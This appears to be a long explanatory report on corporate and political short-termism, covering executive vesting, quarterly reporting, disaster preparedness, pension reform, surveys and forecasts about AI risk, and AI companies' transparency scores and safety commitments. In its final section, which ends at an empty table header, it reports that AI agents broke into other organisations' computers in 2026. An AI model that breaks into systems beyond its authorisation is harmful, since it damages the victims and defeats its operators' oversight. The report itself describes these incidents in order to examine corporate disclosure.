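Asker and colleagues tested whether listed firms react less to new opportunities because of short-termism or because their managers prefer a quiet life. The test relies on managers having little to gain from inflating profit if the share price doesn't respond to it. Where share prices didn't respond to earnings news, listed and private firms reacted equally to new opportunities. The more strongly prices responded, the less listed firms reacted, while private firms behaved the same throughout. Short-termism would produce this pattern, but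 a preference for a quiet life would not.

The comparison assumes that private firms face less short-term pressure. This is plausible for an owner-run family business, but less so for an AI company that has to impress investors at every funding round.

Evidence from tax returns suggests the opposite. *The Long and the Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018) used a representative sample of US corporations, weighted to make listed and private firms comparable. Listed firms invested more overall, especially in research and development (R&D). Firms also devoted a larger share of their investment to R&D after listing, and a smaller share after going private.

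The two studies partly measure different things. Asker and colleagues mainly measured investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machines. Research is riskier, and a firm with thousands of shareholders can spread the risk more widely than a single owner can. Listing on a stock exchange might therefore make firms slower to invest in fixed assets and more willing to fund research. But firms choose when to list, and some may do so because they are about to expand their research.

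Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, dealt with this problem by studying only firms that had applied to go public. Some withdrew after the Nasdaq index happened to fall in the following weeks. Patents from the firms that went public were about 40% lower in quality, on a measure based on later citations, than patents from those that stayed private. Skilled inventors left the firms that went public, but these firms also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

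A stock market listing changes a firm's owners, staff and access to money as well as its time horizon, so Anthropic's listing is not enough reason to expect it to be more short-sighted than OpenAI.

### When executives' shares vest

Executives' pay allows a cleaner test. Companies often pay their chief executives in shares that vest several years later, and many executives sell them soon after they vest. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, used vesting schedules to predict when a chief executive would care most about the current share price. The company had usually set the schedule years earlier, so the vesting dates were unlikely to depend on its current investment opportunities.

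In quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested, growth in R&D and capital spending fell. In the same quarters, companies gave more positive earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts.

This timing is good evidence of short-termism, because competitors, liability for harm and honest beliefs about risk don't change when an executive's shares vest.

Some of the cancelled projects may have been wasteful. If so, cutting them was good for shareholders, though it would be odd for waste to peak just before executives sell. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) found that companies were more likely to buy back shares and announce takeovers when more equity was vesting. The more equity was vesting, the worse the shares performed over the two to three years after a buyback and the four years after a takeover.

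A change in US accounting rules produced similar evidence. The new rule, FAS 123-R, required companies to count unvested share options as an expense, so hundreds of them let executives' options vest early to avoid a drop in reported profit. It took effect at different times depending on when each company's financial year ended. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that when their options vested early, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and then sold more shares.

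None of these studies measured spending on safety. An AI company could cut safety research before a vesting date, or it could speed up safety work to avoid a damaging accident just before executives sell. Total R&D figures wouldn't distinguish the two.

### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

Some research takes so long that a company may lose most of the reward even if its managers are patient. Budish, Roin and Williams studied cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A trial has to run until researchers can tell whether the drug helps patients live longer, which takes less time if the patients are very ill. One trial in advanced prostate cancer took three years, while one in early prostate cancer took 18 years.

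Budish and colleagues counted trials for each type and stage of cancer. Companies and public funders had run more than 17,000 trials for recurrent cancers, which patients rarely survive for long, and fewer than 500 aimed at preventing cancer. Across cancers, a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 9% less research.

Worse scientific opportunities in early cancers probably don't fully explain why research declined as survival rose. Research didn't decline this way for blood cancers, for which regulators often accept earlier signs of success, such as changes in blood counts. The decline was also weaker for publicly funded trials than for private ones.

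However, patents produce the same pattern as impatience. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a company usually files before the trials begin. Suppose a drug would earn $100 million a year until its patent runs out, ignoring the extensions that US law allows. If the company files just as the trial starts, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of sales, worth $1.7 billion without discounting, while an 18-year trial leaves two years, worth $200 million. Even a company with a discount rate of zero would therefore choose the shorter trial.

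Budish and colleagues could not separate the two causes. The patent explanation resembles an external cost, except that the company gives too little weight to a benefit to others instead of a harm. Patients still benefit from the drug after its patent runs out, but the company then earns little from it. Shareholders with longer time horizons wouldn't change this, but a longer patent or an earlier measure of whether the drug works might.

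Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because research was neglected. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that extra research on slow-moving cancers would have been about as productive as past research on blood cancers.

### Would fewer reports make companies more patient?

The US proposal to let companies report half-yearly aims to lengthen their time horizons by changing one rule. Several countries have changed the same rule before, so researchers can test its effect directly. US companies had to report half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970, according to accounting academics' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

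In its proposal, the SEC reviewed studies of such changes, including Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) on the United States, Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) on the European Union, Kajüter and colleagues (2019) on Singapore, and Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021) on Britain.

| Change in reporting | Study | What happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, 1950–1970 | Kraft and colleagues | Investment fell by an economically large amount | Markets, investors and technology have changed greatly since |
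| EU firms had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports | Ernstberger and colleagues | Managers did more to raise current profit, such as cutting optional spending | The study doesn't establish that long-run value fell |
| Singapore required quarterly reports from firms above a certain size | Kajüter and colleagues | Smaller firms lost value, but showed no sign of short-sighted investment | The comparison covers firms near the size threshold |
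| Britain required quarterly reports in 2007 and stopped in 2014 | Nallareddy and colleagues | Firms that stopped reporting quarterly did not significantly increase investment | Many of the British reports had contained no sales or profit figures |

The SEC calls the evidence on companies' real decisions mixed. British firms had less to gain from stopping their reports, because reports without profit figures can't put much pressure on managers to raise profit. The US study tested a bigger change, but in a very different stock market.

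Opponents of the proposal also dispute the US study's findings. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a letter from a research organisation, attributes the fall in investment to closer monitoring, which stopped managers from pursuing their own projects. But the study, as the SEC quotes it, concludes that the decline is "most consistent with frequent financial reporting inducing myopic management behavior".

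The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation also points out that US companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chip factories and research for AI while reporting every quarter. It argues that these projects should be among the first to suffer if quarterly reports discouraged long-term investment. This counts against the claim that quarterly reporting stops all long-term investment. But investors can easily see data centres, and in Stein's model, managers mainly cut what investors can't see. There is also no comparison group of AI companies that report half-yearly.

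The proposal may change less than either side suggests. Most large companies announce their quarterly earnings voluntarily, usually before they file the official report. The accounting academics cite a study of more than 240,000 filings, in which about 80% of quarterly reports followed an earlier announcement, and share prices barely moved when those reports came out. The SEC found that larger companies issue such announcements with more than 90% of their quarterly reports, compared with 56% for smaller companies. Investors would still judge a large company every three months if it dropped the official report but kept the announcement.

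Many critics therefore think pay is a better target. According to a post on the CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025), executives' bonuses typically depend on one year's performance, but US listed companies take about five years on average to recover what they invest. Another three months between reports would make little difference to such projects. The vesting studies support this focus on pay, since investment fell when executives had more shares to sell.

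The same post argues that investors can't be very short-sighted, because US shares cost 42.5 times yearly earnings on average. This argument is less convincing because a high price can fall sharply if one disappointing quarter changes investors' expectations.

Less frequent reporting would also have a drawback. One study that the Committee cites found that the information gap between insiders and investors grows by about 3% between earnings announcements. In another, the share prices of companies that reported half-yearly responded almost twice as strongly to rivals' earnings news as those of companies that reported quarterly, and part of the movement later reversed. Investors who lacked figures for the company itself had apparently read too much into its rivals'.

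If each company can choose how often to report, some may report too rarely even by investors' standards. A company's report also helps people value its competitors, and the accounting academics note that managers may ignore this benefit. The academics still support the proposal because no theory identifies one reporting frequency that is best for every firm.

Investors' horizons can also shorten without any change in reporting. Huang and You's *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* studies US mutual funds that hired their first manager with AI expertise between 2010 and 2023. These funds went from replacing about 60% of their holdings a year to replacing 81%, while similar funds didn't change. Their trades became better predictors of earnings in the next four quarters and worse predictors of earnings two to three years ahead. Huang and You think this was a sensible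 response to tools that work best with short-term data. But companies with more of these funds among their owners adjusted their investment less in response to their share prices, perhaps because those prices had become a worse guide to the distant future. Most of the data predate generative AI.

### The proposal in late 2026

The option to report half-yearly was still a proposal in late November 2026, according to A&O Shearman. Companies that chose it could switch back to quarterly reports the following year. In October, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended the option with the example of a biotechnology company whose product is years from approval. He said such a company has to pay lawyers and auditors for a quarterly report that "basically says nothing" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address*, 2026).

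Counts of the public comments vary widely. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 5,000, and The Daily Upside about 37,000 by early July. The Keep It Quarterly campaign's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) gives more than 200,000 and says 99% were opposed. Some of the difference may come from pre-written campaign letters. On its *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) page, the SEC mentioned only "a large number" of comments and said it was still posting them.

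Even if the SEC adopts the rule, Anthropic may not be free to use it. The National Law Review notes that Nasdaq separately requires listed companies to give shareholders quarterly figures, but expects the exchanges to consider changing such rules. Loan agreements often require quarterly figures too. Partly for this reason, Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* expects most large and mid-sized companies to keep reporting quarterly. In Britain, about 40% of the 100 largest listed companies had moved to half-yearly reporting by 2017, according to the Cato Institute (2026), which supports the US proposal.

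### Too much faith in distant rewards

All these reforms assume that managers care too little about the long term. Barzuza and Talley argue in *Long-Term Bias* (2020) that managers often make the opposite mistake. They draw on research in psychology and behavioural finance, which finds that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. Managers can stay too optimistic for longer about a distant project, because years may pass before results contradict them. They may keep spending shareholders' money on a project that a more sceptical person would drop.

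On this view, impatient shareholders can be useful even if they are wrong about the long term. Suppose a project will cost $100 million and return $80 million in today's money, but its manager expects $150 million. An investor who undervalues distant returns, and so expects only $60 million, will press the manager to cancel it. The investor's bias corrects the manager's overoptimism, and protecting managers from such investors would remove that correction.

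Barzuza and Talley illustrate the argument with case studies of three well-known companies. Such cases are weak evidence of bias, because a sensible gamble can also fail. Larger studies provide better support. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2005) identified chief executives who kept valuable share options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. These executives' investment depended more on their companies' cash than other executives' investment did, as if they thought outside investors undervalued their plans.

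*The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang, 2015) covers about 2,000 campaigns in which hedge funds bought shares in companies and demanded changes. The companies' performance did not decline over the following five years. It should have declined if the funds had traded later profit for quick gains, as such investors are accused of doing. The funds may have chosen companies that were about to improve anyway, but the result is still hard to reconcile with widespread damage from impatient investors.

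Jason Zweig, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal, has raised the same worry about the distant growth targets of giant technology companies. Investors who are willing to wait while an AI company loses money for years aren't necessarily concerned about the harm it could cause. A leader who is confident that AI will cure diseases in 20 years may count those benefits in full, or even overestimate them, and release a system quickly for that reason. Longer-term pay would make such a leader care even more about the benefits but wouldn't correct their estimate of the risk.

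### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Voters judge governments as investors judge managers, and they too have trouble seeing some of what they pay for. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results across US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparing for one.

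Accordingly, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and less than $200 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If that estimate is right, neglecting preparedness harmed the voters themselves.

The $15 figure is less certain than the voting result. Counties that receive money for preparedness may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. Some get the money after a terrible year, and damage would probably have fallen anyway. The National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering estimates instead of observed damage in *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), and still put the saving from federal grants at about $6 per dollar.

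Healy and Malhotra blame short-sighted voters in their paper's title, but poor information could have the same effect. People know when they receive a relief payment, but few know when a drain the government widened has kept their street dry. Gailmard and Patty show in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even rational voters may fail to reward prevention. Voters can't easily tell whether a politician paid for a flood wall because the town needed it or because a favoured contractor wanted the work.

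Voters forget relief fairly quickly too. After the river Elbe flooded parts of Germany in 2002, the government spent generously on the affected areas a few weeks before an election. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that this raised the main governing party's vote share there by seven percentage points. About a quarter of the gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. A government that paid for flood protection years before a flood would therefore be unlikely to win votes for it when the flood came.

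### Budgets in election years

Like vesting dates, election dates are known in advance, so researchers can check whether governments spend more just before them. The hundreds of published estimates disagree. Mandon and Cazals (2019) combined them in a meta-analysis, *Political Budget Cycles*, and concluded that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, but that published studies exaggerate how much they do so because researchers and journals favour striking results.

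The election-year increase in deficits is fairly small even in the countries where it is clearest. *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles* (De Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu, 2023) found that in emerging and developing economies the deficit before interest payments rises by about 0.6% of national income in election years. It is also unclear whether voters want larger deficits. Brender and Drazen (2008) studied 74 countries between 1960 and 2003 and found no group of countries in which larger deficits helped leaders win re-election. In rich countries and long-established democracies, an election-year deficit made re-election less likely.

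Elections seem to move some spending forward, and voters sometimes punish governments for it. Budget deficits are visible, and opposition parties and journalists draw attention to them. A government can more easily neglect something that no official statistic records.

### When governments pay early

Some governments have imposed costs on today's voters for the sake of later gains. Alan Jacobs (2011) asked what made this possible in *Governing for the Long Term*, a history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Pensions offer a clear choice. A government can collect only what it needs to pay this year's pensioners, or it can collect more now and build up a fund for later. Jacobs found that governments had to overcome three obstacles to choose the second course:

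- **Electoral risk.** Voters notice a tax rise at once but pay little attention to gains that are decades away. A government needs to feel fairly safe from defeat, or be able to keep the cost from becoming an issue.
- **Prediction.** Ministers must believe that the investment will really pay off. Long chains of cause and effect are hard to forecast, and ministers may reasonably doubt that their successors will leave the money alone.
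- **Institutional capacity.** Organised groups usually prefer to shift the cost to somebody else. The government must be able to block that escape, so that bearing the cost now becomes the groups' best remaining option.

Canada's pension reform of the late 1990s combined these conditions. Official forecasts implied that contributions would have to rise to more than 14% of covered earnings by 2030. The federal and provincial governments agreed instead to raise them from under 6% to 9.9% within about six years, and to invest the surplus. Ministers had credible forecasts. Because the reform needed the consent of most provinces, governments of different parties shared the blame, and no single government could easily undo it.

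Jacobs studied only one policy, pensions, in four rich democracies, and successful reforms may seem inevitable in hindsight. Pensions are also an unusually easy case, because the people who will retire in 30 years are already alive, so forecasters can count them, and many of them vote. Future people, who would gain from avoiding a permanent catastrophe, can't reward the government that prevents it.

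Jacobs' conditions are still useful for judging AI legislation. The second, that ministers expect the policy to bring long-term benefits, is likely to be the hardest to meet, because experts give them conflicting forecasts and they can't estimate the risk from population tables, as they can for pensions. A minister who refuses to impose early costs for that reason may be uncertain rather than short-sighted. Sharing the blame could reduce the electoral risk of acting, but it wouldn't improve the forecasts.

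### Why rare catastrophes escape the data

Executives and governments both respond to rewards that arrive on known dates, and both tend to neglect investments that are hard for investors or voters to observe. Firms cut research when executives' shares vest, and governments underfund disaster preparation. But firms build data centres and governments build up pension funds when investors or voters can see the investment and believe in the return. The evidence for these specific kinds of neglect is stronger than the evidence for a general bias against the future.

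Measuring the neglect of a rare catastrophe is much harder, since researchers need many similar events to find a pattern. Healy and Malhotra had data on thousands of counties, with disasters every year. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in a century. A country that prepared well and a country that did nothing would then have identical records of damage. If a catastrophe were global, researchers would have no unaffected countries for comparison, and if it killed everybody, nobody could study it.

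Studies of firms are also limited because they measure investments that mostly benefit the firm. Nor can an estimate such as $15 per dollar be scaled up from floods to AI, because insurers and engineers know roughly how often rivers flood and what a flood wall does, but have no comparable records for an AI catastrophe.

Researchers could instead compare what a company or government spends on prevention with what it should spend given the risk. That requires estimating the probability of the catastrophe, and without past cases the estimate has to come largely from expert judgement.

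## Surveys of executives, experts and the public

Vesting dates and investment figures show what executives did, but not whether they knew it would cost shareholders money. Researchers can use surveys to ask them, and to compare what experts and the public want from AI, what they expect, and how much influence they think they have.

### What finance chiefs would give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives how much value their firms would sacrifice to avoid bumpy earnings. Of the executives, 78% would make some sacrifice, though mostly a small one, and 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the earnings analysts expected that quarter.

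The executives generally preferred such measures to accounting adjustments that the rules allow. John Graham said in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that this surprised the researchers. Stein's model suggests that executives may prefer such measures because auditors check the accounts, while investors can't easily see a project that a company has put off.

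In the published abstract, Graham and colleagues write that 78% of the sample "admits to sacrificing" long-term value. In their 2004 working paper, they wrote that these executives "would give up" value, which is safer wording because the question was about what they would do. Executives who would delay a project to meet a target may rarely face that choice, and others who deny they would do it may do so when their bonuses depend on the result. The 78% figure also doesn't show how much money companies lose this way.

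Not every such sacrifice is short-termist. The executives feared a severe market reaction to a missed target, and owners about to sell would want to avoid that reaction, as in Stein's model. The vesting studies recorded what companies did, leaving the motive to be inferred, while the executives in this survey described a motive. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a stronger case that pressure over earnings reduces investment. Neither covers spending that would mainly protect people outside the company.

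### What experts and the public expect from AI

The polling organisation Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed the adults, a nationally representative sample, in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences. The experts' answers represent only those who replied. The table uses the full results from Pew Research Center (2025).

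| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years will be positive | 56% | 17% |
| More use of AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| More use of AI is more likely to harm me than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans within 20 years | 20% | 35% |
| I have little or no control over whether AI is used in my life | 46% | 59% |
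| I would like more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% |
| I worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |
| I have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts and the public have very different expectations of AI but want much the same things. Most experts think they will personally benefit from AI, yet they are about as likely as the public to want more control and to worry about weak regulation. So people who expect AI to go well don't necessarily want fewer rules.

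The public was gloomier than experts about some things but not about truck drivers' jobs, which 33% of adults and 62% of experts expected AI to reduce. Adults were also much less sure. A third didn't know whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts, and 26% didn't know whether they wanted more control, compared with 4% of experts. Unequal information could explain this, but it is also reasonable not to know how a new technology will affect one's own life.

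The questions about control concern the use of AI in the respondent's own life, such as in a job application or a medical test, so they relate only loosely to power over what companies train or release. Similar shares of experts at private companies and at universities felt they had little or no control (46% and 47%), although some of the company experts presumably help build the systems. The public's wish for control has grown since. New Space Economy (2025) describes a 2025 survey in which 61% of respondents wanted more control and 57% felt they had little or none.

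Experts' trust in companies varied more by employer. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies, according to Pew Research Center. Pay and loyalty could explain this gap, but company experts may also know of precautions that outsiders can't see, and people who distrust the industry may avoid working in it. Outsiders' lack of information can't be the only reason for doubt, because many company experts also lacked confidence.

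### Concern is not the same as a vote

People can agree with a pollster that the government should do more about AI without weighing it against other issues. In an election, they have to choose between candidates who also differ on prices, health care and immigration. To measure how much AI matters to voters, pollsters have to ask them to rank it against such issues or say whether it would change their vote.

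Politicians can lose votes by passing rules that most people support, if opponents are more likely to change their vote over the issue. In Pew's survey, 58% of adults worried more about too little regulation of AI and 21% worried more about too much. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over AI, a politician who passed strict rules would gain about 1.2% of the electorate and lose 2.1%.

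Two of Pew's other results suggest why concern may not turn into votes. Majorities in both parties worried more about too little regulation than too much (64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans), so voters may see little difference between the candidates on this issue. And 62% of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, which gives those among them who want better rules less reason to vote on the issue. Election results and campaign money are better evidence of how much AI matters in politics than the number of worried people.

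Polls also give mild and strong opinions equal weight. Employees who sign an open letter about the pace of AI development, as some at AI companies have done, show stronger feelings than people who answer a survey question, but they are not a random sample of their colleagues.

### How soon each group expects progress

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' estimates, made in April and May 2026, of when an AI model would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates, made in May and June, of the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50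 people or did $100 billion of damage.

| Group | Even odds of 80% success on eight-hour tasks by | Chance of a major harm event by 2050 | Expect AI to affect the US positively over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 62% | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% | 69.8% |
| Public | 2037 | 35% | 42.0% |

The dates and probabilities are medians. The public expected slower progress and fewer disasters than the experts, but also less benefit. This complicates the idea that people with little say over AI want more caution because they see more danger. In Pew's survey, the public was more likely than experts to expect "major harm", but that phrase could cover lost jobs or loneliness as well as a deadly accident. If ordinary people underestimate the chance of a deadly accident, better information might make them more cautious.

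The size of the gap also depends on which members of the public are surveyed. Nearly the same share of experts expected a positive effect in both surveys, but the public's share was 17% in Pew's survey and 42% in the panel. The panel's public group consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, and the Forecasting Research Institute reweights their answers to match the US population. Reweighting can correct for differences in age or education, but probably not for an unusual interest in forecasting. The panel also answered nearly two years after Pew's respondents.

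### Experts have been too slow

The experts know more, but they can still be wrong. At the start of the spring 2026 survey, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If that figure doubled only once a year, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, earlier than either the experts or the superforecasters expected.

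The panel had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, and that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them while earlier models had solved three in total.

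In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-term risks. The survey also included short-term questions, 38 of which had answers by mid-2025. On those questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

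The gap between 2028, 2030 and 2037 doesn't by itself show who is right. The record so far supports the earlier dates, though a forecaster who is right about test scores may still be wrong about harm. Even if elections played no part, a minister who planned around the median expert's forecast might prepare too late.

Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, first in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Much of the evidence on AI progress was openly available during those months, so the public's small change may be due more to inattention than to secrecy.

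The panel's forecasts of AGI need more careful interpretation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expected that agreement to come in 2050. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 could still name a later year, because colleagues may take a long time to agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the wording of another of the panel's "third-person" questions.

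### Who is at risk and who is responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

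For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might do within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the lasting loss of democracy worldwide. Concentration of power ranked fourth in average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the four means little. When asked separately for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% of the experts chose concentration of power, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

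The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Their average estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, but for concentration of power it fell only from 18% to 11%. One expert thought the risk from concentration of power would persist because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. The concentration of power category also included the unfair distribution of those benefits, so the 18% doesn't measure unequal power alone.

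On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically rated users and others affected by AI at 4 or 5 for vulnerability. They rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, including governments and regulators, at 4 or 5 for responsibility. Affected people scored 2 or 3 for responsibility. The definition of responsibility combined causing the harm, having a duty to prevent it and being able to prevent it, so a high score could mean any of the three.

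Saeri and colleagues see misaligned incentives in this pattern, which fits the explanation that companies neglect harm because others bear it. But they also note that aviation has the same separation, with passengers the most vulnerable and manufacturers and regulators responsible for safety. In aviation, mandatory standards and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act.

The answers give less support to short-termism as an explanation, because the experts were worried about the next five years. Even at a discount rate of 15%, a harm five years away keeps about half its weight. If these experts are right, ordinary impatience probably doesn't explain why a company would give the danger almost no weight. An executive who expects to leave within two years could still ignore it.

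The experts may be wrong, however. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and each participant rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a 25% chance that it will come by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. Their threshold for deaths was usually much higher than the Institute's, although they could also count harm to democracy or privacy. Experts thus disagree widely even when they aren't defending a company's decision, as the honest-disagreement explanation predicts.

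### Preferences that surveys miss

People's opinions about AI may change as they learn more, and in Pew's survey only 40% of adults had heard or read a lot about it. Researchers can study informed preferences with a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, questions experts and then answers again. But AI companies hold much of the information relevant to such briefings, and the briefings couldn't include what even the companies don't know.

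None of the Pew questions above requires people to weigh an earlier benefit against a later harm, so the answers don't reveal the public's time horizon. Pollsters might learn more by asking whether people would wait five years for new medical treatments if the delay cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. Bostrom's calculations suggest that people who are old or ill would be less willing to wait. Asking the same people how much they would pay to protect themselves, and how much to protect people born after 2100, would help distinguish impatience from indifference to others.

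Future people can't answer surveys, so surveys can measure only how much people alive today care about future people and imagine they would want. In Hauser and colleagues' pool game, everyone knew that the next group would want a full pool. People born in 2080 will presumably want to inherit a safe world too, but nobody can ask them how many years of medical progress they would have given up for it.

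## What AI companies disclose, and when

Most of what the public knows about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it. Voters and legislators who want to judge the risk depend on what those companies publish and when.

### Scoring companies on openness

A team led by researchers at Stanford and other American universities compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their main AI model. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the latest edition works:

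1. The team writes 100 specific questions, called indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.
2. Companies report on their own practices. Seven of the 13 companies in this edition did so. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched for public information itself.
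3. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, after a chance to clarify its practices.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Some of the rise and fall in scores comes from changes in method. In 2024 the team began asking companies for reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between 2 and 6 points.

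Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. They publish many safety test results but often say little about how they ran the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the questions will do better on them, so outsiders can't tell how much a good result means.

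IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to businesses did better than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

The total score is only a rough guide to what outsiders know about danger, because disclosing water use earns as many points as disclosing a risk evaluation. A company could also score well on its published documents while withholding an alarming result, since the team can't search its internal records.

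### Checking promises

Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, beginning with seven in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide to rate each company on public evidence that it had kept the eight commitments. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

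The companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. A company may still protect its weights well and have sensible reasons not to describe how. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

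Some of the promises were also vague about timing. The companies had promised to publish reports on all significant new public models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and some people argued that the promise didn't require a report on the day of release. Even if Google kept its promise, outsiders could not tell for weeks whether it had tested the model.

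### Four incidents and their dates

In 2026, several companies' AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. A company that announced a break-in late may have hidden what it knew, or it may not have known. The date it found out helps show which. In the table, a dash marks a date that is not established.

| Incident | Event | Company aware | Victim or authority told | Public told |
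|---|---|---|---|---|
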